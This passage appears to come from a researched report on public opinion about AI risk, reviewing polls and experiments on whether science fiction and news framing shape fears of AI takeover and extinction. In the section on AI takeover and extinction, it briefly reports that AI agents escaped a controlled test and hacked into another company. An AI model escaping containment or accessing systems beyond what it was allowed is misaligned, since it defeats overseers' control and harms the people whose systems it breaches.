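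Only 39% of people in the lower social grades, who tend to have less education and income, had heard of Uprising, compared with 47% in the higher grades. This is another surprise, because British tabloids often illustrate even harmless stories about AI with the Terminator, so their readers ought to know the idea well. More men than women had heard of it too (48% and 39%). Cave and colleagues suggest that this is because science fiction has mostly been aimed at teenage boys. That is a reasonable guess, but the reason may instead be that men follow technology news more closely.

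### AI takeover and extinction

Recent polls give very different figures for the fear that AI will wipe out humanity, mostly because pollsters ask about it differently. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, reports the highest figure: 73% of Americans were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Four months earlier, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

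These results are compatible, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty has good reason to be concerned but would not call it likely. Quinnipiac's word "threaten" is also milder than "go extinct". Campaigners can quote the 73% to argue that the public is terrified or the 27% to argue that it is fairly calm, though even 27% is extraordinarily high if people mean it literally.

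It is hard to tell whether the fear is growing because, as Our World in Data notes, few surveys have asked the same question about AI over several years. YouGov's polls come close. In a 2023 poll of 20,810 Americans, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. By the end of 2024 the share had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs, though it was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. YouGov (2025) reported that the overall share rose again after March 2025. News might explain this fall and rise better than a steady supply of frightening films would.

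Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company, and that a researcher had left Anthropic over the danger to humanity. Of the 1,277 people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 69% had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development, and 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The three-point change is within the poll's margin of error, so it may not be a real increase. But people who were worried that autumn could have got the worry from the news alone, without the influence of films like *The Terminator*.

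Opinion on what to do about superintelligence depends even more on the choices a poll offers. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported in September 2026 that more than two-thirds of American voters agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause AI development until there were guardrails and to ban superintelligence. But in June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) offered 1,007 likely voters a series of choices, and they preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative, including a ban. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

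The most likely explanation is that many people want some limit on AI development and will accept whichever one the pollster describes. They agree with a ban when it is the only option, but choose something milder if it is offered. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) is consistent with this, as it found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The pollster's own position is also relevant. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for regulation, although it did present each option with the strongest objection to it, which is more than many advocacy groups do. A smaller group holds a firmer view, with Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* putting the share of Americans who think superhuman AI should never be developed at 30%.

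Democrats and Republicans differ more in how much they fear AI than in their views on regulating it. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The AI Policy Institute found negligible differences between the parties' answers to its questions about regulation.

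### Jobs, misinformation and the end of the world

More people worry about nearer problems than about extinction. When YouGov asked Americans about technology in general, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about personal privacy, but only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Some of the 41% may have been thinking of nuclear weapons rather than AI. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, which is the danger most films about AI takeover emphasize.

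Fear of job losses has risen quickly. In March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). People seem to fear this more for others than for themselves. In the YouGov survey from late 2024, 72% were not concerned that AI would take away their own job or reduce their hours. In 2025, YouGov found that fewer people than before expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry, while concern about extinction was rising. The two fears don't always rise and fall together, as they would if both came from a general dislike of AI.

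In Jain's poll of 3,008 voters, only 6% put AI among their top two political issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. About 2% both expected extinction and put AI in their top two, so most of the voters who ranked AI highly must have had something else in mind, perhaps their jobs or electricity bills.

These voters may give extinction a low priority because they "don't care", as Jain's headline puts it, but they could as easily feel helpless. Some may see no point in voting on something they can't change. In Cave and colleagues' survey, 62% of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops, and one explained that "that shit's out of the bottle now". Other voters may have agreed that extinction was likely without thinking about it very hard.

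### Are the Japanese friendlier to robots?

Commentators often claim that Japanese audiences like robots and Western audiences fear them, usually citing friendly robots in manga and the Terminator. Cave and colleagues similarly say that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive than the British about the idea of AI as a friend, citing an earlier Royal Society report.

The international figures on implants give the claim little support. YouGov's summary of its 17-market poll doesn't mention Japan, and attitudes in the rest of Asia vary. In India 38% of respondents would consider a brain chip, as would 35% in Indonesia, while 65% in both Hong Kong and Singapore would not. Sampling accounts for some of this difference, because YouGov polled only urban residents in India and only people online in Indonesia, and these groups are probably younger and keener on technology than the rest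 of the population. The 2022 Japanese survey found a friendly public, but it didn't ask the same questions in any Western country, and most Americans also approve of medical implants.

In 2007 the roboticist Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published the answers of 467 people in seven countries to a standard questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots. The Americans were the most positive, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype of Japanese enthusiasm for robots suggests. About half of the participants came from universities and the rest from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so they don't represent their countries. The result is still a reason to doubt the stereotype. Japanese people may well be happier than the British to have an AI companion but no happier about robots in general. The Japanese series *Evangelion* and *Lain* don't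 make merging look attractive either.

### A single global consciousness

None of these surveys asked people about joining a single global consciousness, and it isn't among the eight ideas that Cave and colleagues tested. Psychologists have asked about mind uploading, which doesn't involve merging minds. The nearest results are indirect. In Pew's survey, 70% thought brain chips would probably go too far in eliminating natural differences between people, though this might refer to everyone becoming equally clever. In the Royal Society's discussions, one participant in Sheffield hoped neural interfaces could help make people "not all just a whole" and allow them some individuality.

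These polls therefore don't establish how the public feels about hive minds. To separate dislike of merging from dislike of coercion, a pollster would have to tell respondents whether people could refuse to join and whether they could leave.

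## Whether science fiction changes what viewers believe

In the survey that comes closest to testing whether stories about merged minds make viewers wary of merging, people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of a related technology, mind uploading. If the stories frightened viewers, the opposite would be expected. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about mind uploading, though not about merging minds. On a scale from 0 (strongly opposed to developing it) to 4 (strongly in favour), the average answer was 1.72, slightly below neutral. Support was 0.27 higher for each step up in how often people watched science fiction.

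The question about viewing had four possible answers, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. The rarest and most frequent viewers were three steps apart, so their support for uploading differed by 3 × 0.27 = 0.81, a fairly large gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. The average person was 1.29 steps up the viewing scale, which puts the rarest viewers' support at roughly 1.4 and the most frequent viewers' at roughly 2.2, just past neutral.

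The researchers calculated the figure of 0.27 by holding constant how absorbed people felt in the science fiction they watched. But they asked about absorption only if someone watched at least a few times a month, and gave everybody else a zero. Holding absorption constant therefore means comparing rare viewers with daily viewers who don't feel absorbed at all, and there can't be many of those. Without adjusting for absorption, the difference per step in viewing frequency is 0.31, and the gap between the least and most frequent viewers is 0.93.

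Neither number shows that watching science fiction made anyone more favorable to uploading. The researchers questioned each person only once, and people who already like technology may choose such films. They adjusted for age, gender, race, education, income, religion, politics and total viewing time, but their nearest measure of a liking for technology was how closely people followed science and technology news. They fairly point out that few people can have held views on uploading strong enough to decide what they watched, but a taste for gadgets or strange ideas would be enough to draw people to science fiction.

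The result still counts against the idea that science fiction has taught its regular audience to dread uploading. The films could have frightened these viewers, who might otherwise have been even keener on uploading, but the survey contains no evidence of this.

Researchers who think stories change beliefs have proposed several explanations. Repeated viewing may slowly change what people consider normal, absorption in a story may make them less likely to question it, or films may give them scenarios that they reuse when they think about the future.

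### Cultivation

Cultivation is the gradual shaping of beliefs by repeated exposure to similar media content. George Gerbner, an American communication researcher, and his colleagues developed the idea in the 1970s to explain how years of watching television affect people. Television repeats a small number of storylines. Somebody who watches for hours every evening sees far more murders on screen than in real life, and may come to think the world is more violent than it is, even if no single programme persuades them.

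Gerbner expected total viewing to matter because he thought the messages were much the same across television. Later researchers put more weight on genre. The 2024 survey's results on uploading support the later researchers, since people's views were clearly connected with science fiction viewing but not with total viewing time.

But cultivation by genre works only if the genre repeats the same message, and science fiction writers disagree about uploading. In "San Junipero", an episode of *Black Mirror*, two dead lovers reunite in a simulated beach town. In "White Christmas", from the same series, a man keeps uploaded minds as imprisoned servants. The survey didn't distinguish fans of either episode from people who watch only space battles. The researchers expected support to rise regardless, reasoning that even a menacing story gives viewers a vivid idea of what a technology could do. They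 may be right, but if frightening films can raise support as well as lower it, cultivation is compatible with almost any survey result, and a positive result is only weak evidence for it.

A better test is to question the same people twice and see whose views change. In 2020, Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,936 Americans in March and 1,205 of them again about six months later. Both times, people said how far they supported the development of AI, public money for AI research and a ban on AI, and their answers gave each of them a score from 0 to 4. The amount of science fiction they watched did not predict any change in the score, with an estimate of 0.02 points for each step up in viewing frequency. Allowing for sampling error, the difference in change between the rarest and the most frequent viewers was between −0.12 and 0.24 points. By comparison, people who followed technology news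 nearly every day moved 0.3 points further in favour of AI than people who seldom followed it.

This rules out a large effect within six months. It is much weaker evidence about cultivation over a lifetime, because any change in the beliefs of someone who has watched science fiction for thirty years may have happened before March 2020.

Viewing did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the statistical model's predicted score in the second interview was 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for non-viewers. Among fans, the predicted score was 1.77 for those who regularly talked about technology and 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that hopeful news made the friendly AIs in films more believable, and that frightening AIs are better to talk about. Both ideas are reasonable, but many fans presumably follow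 technology news and talk about technology too. For people who do both nearly every day, the two effects mostly cancel, leaving fans about 0.2 points below non-viewers. All the combinations together explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in scores, so they are a poor basis for a theory.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, are a better test case for cultivated fear, because armed robots on screen so often turn on people. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested American opinion about these weapons and described the results for Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research. They were responding to a common complaint, which Ed Finn had just repeated in the *New York Times*, that stories about killer robots distort how people think about AI.

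Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen from a list. A randomly chosen half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so they had the films in mind, and the other half answered afterwards. The reminder made no significant difference to opinions in the sample as a whole. With 500 people in each half, the experiment would usually have detected a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations, so a large effect is unlikely. Calling the weapons "killer robots" made no significant difference either. Carpenter had reported the same result for the label after an earlier survey, and concluded that people fear killer robots because such machines are scary, regardless of the name.

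People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons. Young and Carpenter found that asking the film questions first increased opposition further, but only among the most dedicated fans. The difference between fans and everyone else has the same weakness as the uploading survey. The effect of question order is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned the order at random. But it rests on a small part of the sample, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will eventually find an effect in one of them by chance.

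A reminder is also a mild treatment, because most Americans have known about the Terminator for decades. The experiment shows that reminding them of him changes little. It can't show what they would think of autonomous weapons if nobody had made the films. But when people explained their fears in their own words, only a few referred to science fiction. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons for not wanting a machine to decide whom to kill, and they could have had those reasons without seeing any films.

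### Narrative transportation

Researchers think a story's claims are more persuasive to people who are absorbed in it, a state called narrative transportation. Someone who is picturing events and worrying about the characters has less attention left for objections, and the events may feel a little like personal experience. In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave people a story about a little girl's murder in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to those the story implied.

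In the 2024 survey, how mentally and emotionally immersed people said they felt while watching science fiction had no significant connection with their support for uploading. If transportation explains the link between science fiction and uploading, the most absorbed viewers should support uploading most. Absorption accounted for only 0.03 of the 0.31 difference per step of viewing, and that 0.03 could easily be chance.

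Absorption was more closely related to answers on the survey's other questions. More absorbed viewers were more in favour of terraforming (changing another planet so that people can live on it) and more likely to expect that people would develop both technologies. But rare viewers automatically scored zero for absorption, so the score partly reflects whether someone watches science fiction at all. People who report being deeply immersed in the genre may also just love it.

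An experiment avoids some of these problems. Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, randomly assigned students to watch one of two full-length films and analysed the answers of 56 of them. One group saw *Robot & Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. The other saw *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film unrelated to robots, in which journalists interview the inventor of a time machine. The students then filled in a questionnaire about robots that care for old people, and answered most of the same questions again online about two weeks later.

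The students who had seen the robot film had a much clearer idea of what such robots might do. They scored one point higher on a five-point scale, and the difference was still 0.97 two weeks later. This effect is not surprising, because one statement on the questionnaire was "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", and these students had just watched a robot do chores for an elderly man.

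The film did not clearly make them more willing to use such a robot. Willingness was 0.16 points higher in the robot group right after the film and 0.12 points higher after two weeks, but neither difference was close to statistically significant. With so few students, the true immediate effect could have been anything from a drop of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds.

Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. The film raised clarity by 1.00. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 more agreement that robots of this kind fitted the student's own principles and outlook, and each extra point of agreement went with 0.79 more willingness to use one. The indirect effect is the product of these three numbers, 0.30, and was statistically significant. However, random assignment supports only the first step, the film's effect on clarity. Students who found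 robots compatible with their principles may have felt that way before the experiment. If the 0.30 is real, the film must also have reduced willingness in some other way, because the overall rise was only 0.16. Appel and colleagues accept this, and suggest that a clearer picture of a robot carer might repel some people.

Transportation, or absorption in the story, explained very little here. The two films were almost equally absorbing, scoring 5.18 and 5.21 out of 7, and the results barely changed when Appel and colleagues took each student's absorption into account. Fifty-six students are too few to settle the matter. An earlier experiment by two members of the team offers slightly more evidence that storytelling has an effect, because people who read a short story about a robot found it less eerie than did people who read an information leaflet. In both experiments, any influence on feelings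 about robots was reassuring, but Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a film about dangerous technology and human arrogance might have had the opposite effect.

Absorption may also work less well in stories set far from ordinary life. Appel and colleagues cite experiments in which people read stories containing information and then took a quiz about the real world. Readers used information from the stories in their answers, but less often when the story was set in a fantastic world than in a familiar one. Viewers watching a cyborg merge with a computer program likewise have many reminders that the story is fiction.

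### Ready-made scenarios

A story can influence viewers without persuading them of anything. Few people have any experience of a rebellious machine, and nobody has met a merged mind, so when asked about them, people may rely on whatever images come to mind, and films have supplied many. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge an event more likely if they can easily imagine it. *Learning From Fiction* (2009) draws on psychological research to argue that fiction may affect which developments people expect and how heavily they weigh the risks.

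People may borrow their pictures of the future from films without expecting the future to look like that. There is much better evidence that they borrow these pictures than that they expect them to come true, although how often people mention science fiction depends on how long they have to answer. When Brewer and colleagues asked what first came to mind about AI, 11% of Americans named something from science fiction, most often the *Terminator* films. In the British survey by Cave and colleagues, about 2% of answers mentioned fiction. In interviews of between half an hour and an hour, almost everyone eventually mentioned films.

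For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest. None was studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. Half of the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and half in 2024 and 2025. The students described the worst and best futures with AI and robots that they could imagine, however unlikely, and separately said what they expected to happen.

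The students easily imagined bad futures in which machines rose up, ruled as dictators or left people with nothing to do. They often filled in the details by naming a film, and about a third sometimes gave a title instead of a description, as in "Like the Matrix!" Of the 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction without being prompted. Some had picked up the plots from jokes and conversation, and one said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

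The good futures that students imagined had little detail. Healthcare would be better, countries would be safer, and robots would do the washing-up. One student started from robot vacuum cleaners and went on to imagine a house that obeys spoken commands, which people can already buy. Only a few students drew on films for their good futures, and some of those used the pleasant opening, before the plot goes wrong. More than half said that the bad future was easier to imagine. Some who said the good future was easier seemed to mean that they preferred it.

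Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an imagination gap. They argue that people can picture and narrate bad futures with AI much more easily than good ones because their culture contains many more bad ones. They think this matters politically, since people who can't describe a future they want will have trouble asking for it. They recommend backcasting, an exercise in which a group agrees on a desirable future and works backwards to the steps that would lead there.

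The interviews are better evidence that the gap exists among these students than of what causes it. Vicsek and Pinter had no comparison group of people who had grown up without *Terminator*, and such a group would be hard to find in Budapest. Trouble may be easier to describe than contentment. Dante's *Inferno* had more readers than his *Paradiso* long before Hollywood existed. One of the students made a similar point, saying that a future in which everyone is happy offers less drama. On this view, filmmakers and students both produce dystopias because dystopias make better stories, and the films explain the details (the Matrix, the red-eyed robots) more than the gap.

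The second round of interviews suggests that films play a smaller role. Students who had used ChatGPT and similar tools drew on that experience more and on science fiction less, and talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. We would expect this if people had been using films to fill a gap in their knowledge. But experience did not make good futures much easier to picture, so a lack of it can't be the whole explanation for that difficulty either.

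### From imagining a future to expecting it

Most of the Budapest students did not treat films as forecasts. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. The rest typically thought that films exaggerated a real problem, in part because a film needs conflict to hold an audience. Those who thought something like a machine takeover might happen usually put it one or two centuries away. A few reacted against the films' pessimism and became more hopeful about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect.

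Two larger surveys found that people can picture a future without expecting it. In the 2024 survey, frequent viewers of science fiction favoured uploading more, but overall they were not significantly more likely to think anyone would achieve it. If familiar scenarios make events seem probable, these viewers should have been more likely to expect uploading to succeed, since films about it all show it working, even when the results are horrible.

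The other survey, *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022), included an AI takeover in a list of things AI might be able to do. Of the 1,222 Americans surveyed, 228 ticked "take over the world" and 624 ticked "replace human jobs". People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to tick the takeover. They were more likely to tick job losses and surveillance, but so were people who got their information from the news. The questions about AI's abilities and about information sources both let people tick as many answers as they liked, so some of these links may come from people who tick a lot of boxes.

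Nader and colleagues found a small connection between thinking that entertainment represents AI realistically and thinking that AI could take over the world. Of the people who considered the portrayals realistic, 24% thought AI could take over, compared with 19% of those who didn't. They report the difference as statistically significant, with a less than one in a hundred probability of arising by chance, but when only those two groups are compared, the probability is nearly one in five. The published figure may come from a test that also included people with no opinion on realism.

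It is also hard to know whether films shaped viewers' beliefs or the beliefs came first. Someone who calls *The Terminator* realistic may have learned from it that machines could seize power, or may have already concluded this from reading about AI. People who found films realistic were more optimistic about AI than people who found films unrealistic (83% against 64%, leaving out the undecided), less likely to mention job losses, and far more likely to think they could feel affection for an AI. They may have had *Her* in mind, in which a lonely man falls in love with his operating system. Over half of those who rated it called it realistic, compared with 35% for the *Terminator* films.

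Nader and colleagues also showed clips from *Terminator 2* to groups of students and staff at a Texas university. Only one participant thought an AI doomsday was realistic, and that person rejected the film's version. They said a superintelligent AI would more likely destroy the world by accident while trying to "optimize some product". A survey would count this participant as believing in an AI apocalypse, and the belief would be attributed to the film even though the participant's idea isn't in it.

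### Kitzinger's critical audiences

Jenny Kitzinger, a media researcher at Cardiff University, had argued for years that officials and scientists underestimate audiences in this way. For *Science fiction fears?* (2008), Hughes and Kitzinger listened to 133 people in 20 discussion groups across England and Wales talk about genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Together, the participants named more than 40 books and films. From that count alone, one might conclude that fiction dominated public thinking.

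Hughes and Kitzinger looked at how people used references to fictional characters such as Frankenstein. Some used Frankenstein as shorthand for scientists who create life without thinking about the consequences. Others used him to make fun of people who worried. One woman said the phrase "Franken foods" always made her laugh "because it's so ridiculous", and joked about monster carrots chasing people down the street. A simple count of references would treat her mention of Frankenstein the same as one from a frightened opponent of modified crops.

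Fiction mattered more when people knew little about a technology. For nanotechnology, it was often the first source they thought of and sometimes the only one. One participant knew of it because the Borg use it to strengthen their bodies, and others remembered tiny robots healing an android in *Star Trek* or a shrunken submarine travelling through a patient in *Fantastic Voyage*. Several of these machines are medical and helpful, so even people who had learned about nanotechnology entirely from fiction did not necessarily picture it as frightening. Hughes and Kitzinger concluded that how news reports first present a technology, including who is developing it and why, matters more than its image in science fiction.

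*Questioning the sci-fi alibi* (Kitzinger, 2010), which draws on official documents and interviews with scientists and policymakers, found that they often blamed science fiction for public resistance without strong evidence. Kitzinger calls this an alibi because it lets them dismiss concerns as irrational instead of answering them. SCARR, the British research network that published the work on the discussion groups, describes references to fiction as "hooks" on which people hang worries about the social and political side of a technology.

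When New York City's police later began using a robot dog, residents and council members compared it to the machines that hunt people in "Metalhead", another episode of *Black Mirror*. The police ended the contract in April 2021. Blaming the objections on television would not have explained why the police wanted a robot dog. The episode gave critics a memorable image and perhaps made their objections more forceful, but these events don't show whether they would have accepted the dog if the episode had never been made.

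The Budapest interviews support Kitzinger's view that audiences know films aren't predictions. Vicsek and Pinter think science fiction can still influence viewers, because a person can disbelieve every dystopia and still be unable to imagine any other future. The two positions are fairly compatible, since Kitzinger's argument is mostly about whether films cause fear of a technology, while Vicsek and Pinter's is about which futures people are able to discuss.

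Both rely on what people say about films, and people don't always know what has influenced them. Eight of the Budapest students said that science fiction had not affected their views of AI, but seven of those eight had brought it up themselves. They may be right, since people can mention a film without believing it, but someone who is critical of science fiction may still be affected by it without noticing. Testing for such an effect requires comparing people who did and didn't see something, and these comparisons have so far found modest effects or none.

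### Why the results point in different directions

Science fiction viewers were more in favour of uploading, no more or less in favour of AI in general, and, if they were devoted fans, more opposed to autonomous weapons. Other surveys have found viewers more favourable to therapeutic cloning, gene editing and robotic space probes. These findings would conflict only if science fiction had a single effect on a general fear of technology. Uploading offers people the chance to outlive their bodies, whereas the only benefit autonomous weapons might offer them is a safer army. A person can consistently want the first and oppose the second, whether or not they watch science fiction.

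The researchers also measured viewing in different ways. In the 2024 survey and in Brewer and colleagues' study, people reported how often they watch the genre. Young and Carpenter counted how many titles people had seen from a list of well-known ones, several of them about killer robots. Someone who watches cheerful space adventures every night would score high on frequency but might score low on the list. If particular stories matter more than the genre as a whole, surveys of frequency will combine opposing effects, which could average out to near zero.

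Self-selection can also produce either result. Science fiction attracts both people who love technology and people who expect it to end badly and enjoy watching that happen. The mix probably differs between audiences. None of these surveys measured what people thought before they started watching science fiction, and most of them started in childhood.

Finally, the researchers asked about different things. One who reports that science fiction "shapes views of AI" may be talking about what people can picture, while one who reports that it doesn't may be talking about what they support. A film can give people a clearer idea of a robot without making them want one, as happened with *Robot & Frank*, and a student can describe the Matrix in detail without expecting to live in it.

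An experiment on uploading could remove several of these differences. "San Junipero" and "White Christmas" come from the same series and involve much the same technology, but the first shows people living happily together after death, while the second shows digital copies of people being enslaved. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch one of these episodes or something unrelated. They would then need to ask separately whether people wanted uploading, expected it and could describe it, and repeat the questions some months later.

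## How the wording and images of news change support for AI

A news story can present AI as a helper or a catastrophe, and illustrate it with a photograph of a smart speaker or the Terminator. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested the effects of both choices on 1,936 American adults. A single hopeful or alarming sentence slightly changed support for AI, and the pictures had no effect by themselves. Researchers have since changed opinion more with longer or more specific texts, at least for the few minutes before they measured it.

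### One sentence and two pictures

The survey ran from 17 to 27 March 2020. Everyone first read a definition of AI that ended by mentioning "computers being able to think for themselves", so even the people who read nothing else saw a slightly dramatic description.

The researchers then randomly gave each person one of four wordings. One group read only the definition. Another read the social progress frame, that some people say AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". A third read the Pandora's box frame, that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". The fourth group read both sentences in random order.

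Each person also got one of four image options: no picture, an Amazon Echo Dot with the logo of Apple's Siri, two household robots, or two film villains. The villains were a Terminator, shown with the Skynet logo, and Ultron, the robot that tries to wipe out humanity in an *Avengers* film. The four wordings and four image options made 16 combinations, with about 120 people in each.

Afterwards, people gave their views on developing AI, publicly funding research on it and banning it. Their combined score ran from 0 (opposed to AI) to 4 (in favour), with 2 as neutral.

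| Wording | Average support |
|---|---|
| Definition only | 2.50 |
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |
| Both sentences | 2.55 |

Only the gap of 0.18 between the two opposed sentences was statistically significant. Neither sentence differed significantly from the definition alone, so the experiment can't show whether the hopeful one raised support, the alarming one lowered it, or both. The drop of 0.09 after the alarming sentence could reflect a true drop of about 0.2 or a very slight rise.

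Bingaman and colleagues report the gap as *d* = 0.17, but their printed averages and standard deviations imply a value closer to 0.20, and rounding doesn't explain the difference. The average they give for the whole sample, 2.65, can't be right because no wording group scored above 2.59. Their table of variances implies about 2.50. These errors don't affect the conclusion, since the effect is small on either figure. The choice of sentence accounted for about 0.6% of the variation in people's support.

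The pictures had no significant overall effect, but they seemed to matter in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read the hopeful sentence beside the Echo Dot and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the alarming sentence beside the film villains. The true gap is probably smaller than 0.48, because these are the highest and lowest of 16 small groups, which chance alone would typically separate by about 0.3. The match between text and pictures in both groups and the significant test for combinations support a real effect.

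Even the people who read about the end of humanity alongside a picture of a Terminator averaged above 2, which means they leaned slightly towards AI.

A Terminator photograph doesn't seem to turn readers against AI by itself, perhaps because it reminds some of danger and others of a favourite film. But Stuart Russell complained that such pictures make autonomous weapons look fictional, and a measure of support for AI wouldn't detect that effect.

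### Longer and more specific messages

In May 2024, researchers surveyed roughly 3,000 Americans and gave some of them a mock news article of just over 400 words. One group read that AI would bring more accurate diagnoses, better policing and teaching tailored to each child. Another read a gloomy version on the same subjects, which included a warning that students might stop learning to write. A control group read only a definition of AI.

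On a seven-point scale, the hopeful article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points and the gloomy one lowered it by 0.67. That gap of 0.91 points is about 15% of the scale, compared with less than 5% for the two sentences in 2020. The gloomy article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and reduced trust in science by 0.22, while the hopeful article had no clear effect on either.

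The exact numbers may be unreliable for two reasons. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. That left 1,330 people in the control group and 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If the groups started out equal, the article groups lost more than a third of their members, and those who remained were probably more patient or more interested in AI. This weakens the comparisons with the control group more than the comparison between the articles. The published results also give the same figures, 0.24 and −0.67, for a separate question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error.

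In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested messages about AI's environmental effects on 2,142 Americans. Positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for government subsidies to help people adopt AI. They also changed people's general feeling about AI.

Short messages can change support for AI if they are specific. In December 2022, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues showed Americans real tweets about AI image generators (*Artists or art thieves?*, 2024). A tweet in which a company founder called AI images real art raised support for AI art by 0.23 points on a 0-to-4 scale. A tweet from the artist R. J. Palmer, who was "extremely concerned", lowered it by 0.28. A *New York Times* tweet that presented both sides of a dispute over an art prize had no clear effect. The 0.51-point gap between the effects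 of the founder's and the artist's tweets is nearly three times the gap between the two sentences in 2020.

People can picture an illustrator losing work more easily than the end of humanity, and few can have had settled views on image generators in 2022. The tweets also included pictures and named senders, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the wording. Palmer's tweet had a stronger effect on people who watched more science fiction, but this was one of several subgroup checks and may be due to chance.

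Changing individual words seems to matter much less. Critics often object when journalists write that AI "thinks" or "decides", because readers may come to believe the software has a mind. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages about chatbots or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while others read about "the mechanisms behind them". On nearly every question, including those about jobs and losing control of AI, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the versions.

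Another 97 people read unedited warnings about catastrophe, one of which compared AI with nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a clearly more negative view of AI's effect on society. They also expressed less trust in safety testing, but this result is less certain because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading and analysed this group on its own. The drop may simply be due to the change in questions. The warnings didn't clearly change how far people agreed that humans might lose control of AI, which is surprising because one would expect such texts to increase that fear most.

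### Do extinction warnings distract people?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This advice assumes that worrying about extinction makes people worry less about biased software or lost jobs.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the assumption in three experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would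 differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be. If extinction warnings distract people from present harms, the ratings for those harms should fall.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
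| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *p*-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the *p*-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their *p*-values because they were testing 69 predictions, which they had registered in advance.

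The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven results about present harms also rose slightly, whereas they would have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. Only one of the six increases was statistically significant after adjustment.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 in May, which only just missed statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement in June with more people and found a small rise, and their published figures are consistent with a true drop of at most about 0.2 points. A simple average of May and June gives a drop of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale. Their title is therefore a little too confident. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more accurately that talk of distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less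 alert to current ones.

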